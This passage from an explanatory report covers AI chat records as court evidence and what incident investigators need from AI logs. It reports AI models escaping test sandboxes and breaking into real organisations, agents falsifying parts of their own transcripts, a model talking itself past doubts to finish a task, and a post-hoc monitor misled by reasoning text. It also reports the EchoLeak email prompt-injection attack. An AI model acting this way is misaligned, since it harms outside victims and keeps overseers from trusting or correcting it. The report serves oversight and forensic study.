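Xing and colleagues point out that the authenticity of the chats in *Rinderknecht*, *Garcia* and *Raine* depends on seized devices, trust in the companies' logs or later admissions rather than cryptography. The dispute over edited replies in *Garcia* might have tested that trust in the company's logs, but the case settled.

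### When the defendant has the only full copy

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate also alleges that OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

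Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations, so the public part of the record is what he chose to film. Collins and colleagues note that it contains no specific discussion of killing anyone. The unseen part might contain such a discussion, or warnings from the chatbot that would help OpenAI, or neither. According to the lawsuit, Adams had never used ChatGPT, so her estate had no account of hers to export records from.

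OpenAI's first statement called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company would review the filings, but it didn't address the merits of the allegations. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason to refuse to hand over the chats before a lawsuit, since they belonged to another person's account. Refusing is also very different from destroying the chats, because the estate can ask a judge in a lawsuit to order OpenAI to produce them.

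Soelberg's estate has since sued OpenAI as well, in a federal case called *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI asked the federal court to stand aside because of the Adams case in California state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the second case. His order was about which court should hear the claims, but it could also affect the evidence. If both estates obtain the chat history and can compare their copies, OpenAI would struggle to explain any difference between them. Identical copies would prove less, because both would come from the same database.

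### Genuine chats that a court may not see

Lawyers can also dispute whether a chat may be used in court at all. Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over notes for his legal defense that he had drafted with Claude. The dispute in *United States v. Heppner* was about privilege, so better proof that the notes were genuine could only have made them more useful to the prosecution.

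Claiming privilege also makes it hard to tell the jury later that a chat is fake, because someone who argues that the chat is a confidential part of their defense has practically admitted to writing it.

### Proposed rules on AI evidence

Federal rule-makers have been studying AI evidence for about three years and have two drafts. Neither is in force.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply when someone offers an AI system's output in place of an expert's opinion. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot whether the signature on a lease looks forged and offer its answer as evidence. The landlord would have to show that the method is reliable, normally through a human expert. The rule would not affect a tenant who only wants to prove what a chatbot said.

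The draft would still matter for record-keeping because its accompanying note tells judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what is deleted, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that wanted courts to accept its system's conclusions would have a reason to keep better logs.

The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 until February 16, 2026. The Committee then rewrote the rule but decided in May not to publish the new version, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either draft is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.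 In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence in two steps:

1. The party that suspects a fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item with generative AI.
2. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

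The second step is harder to meet than the ordinary standard. Testimony such as "that's what I saw" would usually no longer be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

The draft covers text as well as images and sound, but only if generative AI made the fake. The stricter test could apply if the tenant asked a chatbot to write a false transcript, but it would not apply if the tenant typed the same false words into the page with the browser's own tools. This distinction makes little sense for chat records, because the simplest forgeries don't need AI.

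The Committee is keeping Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts have seen few challenges to suspected deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey (1.6%) had dealt with one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### Timestamps and seals in the EU

EU law gives legal effect to some of the cryptographic tools described earlier. Under a 2014 regulation known as eIDAS, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. For a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from a company that a national regulator supervises, courts must also presume that the date and time are correct and that the data have not changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise.

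A US certificate under Rule 902(14) only allows a copy to be shown to the jury. If a tenant obtained a qualified timestamp on an exported chat in March, an EU court would start by presuming that the same file existed in March. It would not presume that the chat was unedited before then.

Qualified electronic seals would help more. A seal is a signature by an organization, and courts must presume that the sealed data are unchanged and come from that organization. If a provider sealed each answer and later denied sending one, it would have to disprove its own seal. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, and courts must presume that their entries are unaltered and in the right order. A provider could use one for its log, but eIDAS does not require it to.

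### Are sworn custodians and penalties enough?

Courts have long relied on evidence that one side controls, such as company accounts and medical files, with considerable safeguards against falsification. A custodian who signs a false certificate risks prosecution for perjury. Falsifying or destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company would probably need help from several employees to rewrite a chat, and the false version would have to match backups, access logs and billing records that a good lawyer might request.

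Civil courts can also penalize a party for losing evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party loses electronic data needed for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep the data, and the data can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the data, the judge can tell the jury to assume the data were unfavorable to that party, or even decide the case against it. In July 2026, news organizations asked a court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

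These rules also bind users. A tenant who deletes the "three months" answer after deciding to sue is destroying evidence.

But the duty to keep data begins only when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the charity's log of the March conversation expired in April under its normal policy, and the tenant first complained in June, the charity probably did nothing wrong. Someone also has to notice the loss. A user may remember a conversation that was deleted, but changing one sentence leaves no gap to notice. If the user kept no copy, the jury has to choose between the user's memory and a certified log.

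The survey of judges can count only the fakes that somebody challenged, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to lead to an indictment. The case ended without a ruling on authenticity, and the fabrication became public only at the informant's sentencing. Nobody has established that AI was involved.

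The Post Office prosecutions in England show the danger of presuming that computer records are reliable. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, using shortfalls recorded by its accounting system, Horizon. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. In 2019 a judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

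The Post Office's witnesses testified under oath, and the Post Office had a legal duty to disclose evidence that helped the defense, but neither prevented the convictions. A tamper-evident log could have shown which accounts someone had changed remotely, and when. It wouldn't have prevented all the convictions, since a bug can record a false shortfall from the start.

Existing safeguards therefore seem adequate when two opposing parties each have a copy, as when police have seized a phone and the provider keeps a log. They are much weaker when the defendant controls the only full copy, as in the Adams estate's case. Penalties may deter the defendant from changing that copy, but they don't give the other side a way to check it. The estate could check it against a signed receipt from the time of the conversation or a web proof, but it has neither.

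Someone in that position can still limit the damage. A written demand to preserve the chats makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit. The lawyers can also ask the judge to have the company export the complete history at the start of the case and file its hash with the court. The hash would expose any later change to the exported history, which matters because these lawsuits can last for years, but it wouldn't reveal changes made before the export.

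## What do investigators need from records after an AI incident?

A court mainly has to decide whether a record is genuine and who is liable. AI incident investigators also have to find out why the system acted as it did and whether it would do so again, and a transcript of the conversation is rarely enough to show that.

### What investigators have to reconstruct

Accident investigators in fields such as aviation usually look for a chain of causes instead of a single culprit. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this approach to AI and distinguish three kinds of cause:

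- System factors come with the agent wherever it runs. Examples are its training data, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular case, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or an email with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes observable behavior and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

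In the office manager's case, software that drops instructions during compaction would be a system factor, and a task long enough to trigger compaction would be a contextual factor. Mistaking the only signed copy of a contract for a duplicate would be a cognitive error. Each has a different remedy, so investigators need records that let them tell the causes apart.

| What to reconstruct | Records that would show it | In the office manager's case |
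|---|---|---|
| The model's input | System prompt, user's messages, files and web pages, compaction summaries | Whether "ask before deleting anything" was still there |
| Its actions | Tool calls, results and errors | The delete command and the forty file names |
| The settings in force | Exact model and software versions, permissions, active safeguards, recent changes | Whether the agent could delete files without approval |
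| Who could have intervened | Approval requests, alerts and who received them | Whether anyone saw a warning in time |
| What people knew, and when | Earlier complaints, internal messages, dated reports | Whether the company already knew that its agent lost instructions |

Ezell and colleagues cover the input, the actions and the settings in detail. They want incident reports to include the exact model version and a redacted log, while the developer keeps the complete log for investigators who ask for it. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to run the episode again.

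Some evidence never enters an agent's log. For example, screenshots from a browser session won't show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Users may have to supply such details.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, similar to Anthropic's 30 days, and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions. The initial period is long enough only if somebody notices the incident within that time.

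### Who holds the flight recorder?

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously record what the machine's sensors detected and relevant parts of its internal state. They considered this record essential for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident.

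An airliner's data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and a second recorder captures sound in the cockpit. These records can be lost too. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound, recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time.

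The comparison between flight recorders and AI logs fails mainly because of who controls the evidence. Boeing builds an aircraft, but an airline flies it, and after a crash government investigators take the recorders to a laboratory. Air traffic controllers have separate recordings of radar and radio. Boeing's engineers can help interpret the data, but Boeing doesn't hold the only record. An AI provider may build and run the model, write and store the log, and decide who reads it.

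A tamper-evident log doesn't remove this difference, because the operator and the other parties still have to arrange access to its contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out about their own "flight recorder" for agents.

A plane crash is also hard to miss, whereas an AI agent can break into a company's systems without anyone noticing for months.

### How Anthropic found four break-ins

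On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

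In the tests, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into the systems of an unrelated company.

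The earliest of these attacks happened in April. Nobody monitored the tests live, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own incident, the transcripts might have stayed unread for much longer.

The search, which Anthropic carried out with help from an AI agent, covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

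Anthropic describes a much wider search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Outsiders have to trust both the choice of transcripts and Claude's review of them.

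The January attack was discovered about seven months later only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If the same attack had happened in a customer's account, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy within 30 days, long before anyone looked for it.

### What the transcripts showed

The transcripts contained the prompts, the actions in order and the models' reasoning. They showed that none of the prompts had specified which systems Claude could attack, and that each of the seven runs in the four incidents had lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so there had been time to intervene.

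An intervention would have had to be well timed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a message limiting the task to the named systems, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The early Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to end its own test, but another misconfiguration prevented it.

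Anthropic still had to correct its September account. It had written that the malicious software was available for about 90 minutes, but the repository had removed it in less than an hour. It had also written that the research model got into several neighboring systems, but the model had tried several and entered only one. The victims and the repository presumably have their own server logs, which investigators could use to check such details independently.

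Anthropic had more trouble explaining why the models had acted this way. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

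### Why reasoning text is incomplete evidence

The reasoning text contained useful information that the list of actions did not. It showed that Opus 4.7 had recognized its target as a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It also showed that Mythos 5 had briefly considered whether it was on the real internet, noted that its plan would then be "NOT okay", and talked itself out of the idea.

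But a model can leave out what influenced it or argue for what it was going to do anyway. Anthropic therefore tested Mythos 5's explanation with experiments:

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model in the original run clearly said so in about 1% of its actions |
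| Added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often, in roughly 45% |
| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Asked about harm to real systems and called the question a private note | The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13% |

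Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a way that favored finishing the task. The experiments support this, but they don't establish what the model "believed". Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubts. Anthropic found no single root cause in the training, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

A single transcript can also make a model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic pointed out that the research model stopped by itself once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The original transcript was accurate, but someone without access to the model couldn't have discovered that the outcome it recorded was unusual.

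Compaction complicated the analysis further. The software had compacted the Mythos 5 run twice, replacing older turns with a summary. The model had almost stopped acknowledging possible real-world harm before the second compaction, but acknowledged it in about 40% of answers just after. An investigator would need the summary from that compaction to explain the jump.

Reasoning text can even mislead the software that looks for incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning and about 50% when they didn't. Investigators would be wise to read the model's actions before its reasoning.

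*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a harmful action by itself shows a model is misaligned. Researchers who have looked into worrying behavior have mostly found harmless explanations. At Anthropic, the first explanation was harmless, but closer study weakened it. In both situations, investigators needed more than the original log.

### A product whose key records aren't public

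Anthropic's tests left unusually complete records, but investigators often have much less to work with when a product is in everyday use. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it.

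Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the flaw from public information. They could tell that Copilot's software had not blocked the malicious email or the leak. But they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or had recognized them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Marking more clearly where each text came from might fix the first problem, while the second might require changing how the model responds to commands it shouldn't follow.

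To decide between them, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need its change log. Microsoft may have all of these records, and may have good reasons not to publish details that could help attackers. It could still show the records to an independent investigator in confidence.

Other companies may not have kept such records. Tziakouris and Biasiotto (2025) argue in *A Forensic Logging Framework for LLMs* that existing systems don't give investigators reliable records for reconstructing an incident. They have an interest in this claim because they are proposing their own logging system, but EchoLeak at least shows that outsiders can work out little from a public security notice.

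### What outside investigators could see in 2026

Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 attack but withheld the others, saying in July that it needed to protect the affected organizations. It also signed an eight-week agreement, with extensions allowed, for METR to investigate independently. METR would get transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could give it confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

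In a separate incident, outsiders had the records from the start. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The Institute published its report on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. This is closer to how aviation handles records, because the company that built the model did not control the only record.

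The investigation at OpenAI depended much more on the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent on OpenAI's premises studying the attack on Hugging Face for METR. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the team could investigate. It first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

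The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so software outside the agent's control needs to write the log.

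Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had deliberately presented a misleading picture. A model from another company could have provided a second opinion, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

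OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but a government investigator with a legal right to the records wouldn't have had this worry.

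METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety work took place on varying terms:

- For a review of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and could comment on the redactions in the public version.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions.
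- For a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access and some internal information. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

METR had much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published on November 5. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still use that evidence to reach its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's account of it.

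### When a company has to report an incident

All of these reviews depended on the companies' consent. Reporting laws are beginning to require some disclosure, but mostly to authorities rather than the public.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first.

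The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so investigators need dated alerts and internal messages as well as the agent's log. The duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, when most of the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a hiring tool starts rejecting every applicant over fifty and the provider rewrites the system prompt to see whether that helps, nobody can rerun the original tool unless the provider saved the old prompt. The provider can make such changes without permission once it has notified the authorities, so saving an exact copy of the system first would protect the evidence better than notice alone.

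Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under a 2025 draft of their code of practice, these reports were to include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or which information to use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

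1. unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
3. loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
4. a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

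The four Claude break-ins probably don't qualify, because Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. The OpenAI incident is closer to the fourth kind, because agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, but it would qualify only if it also showed a higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to tell California that its model broke into several companies.

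The public can't request these incident reports under California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027, but outsiders won't be able to use them to check individual cases. If a developer redacts a safety document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no such period for incident transcripts.
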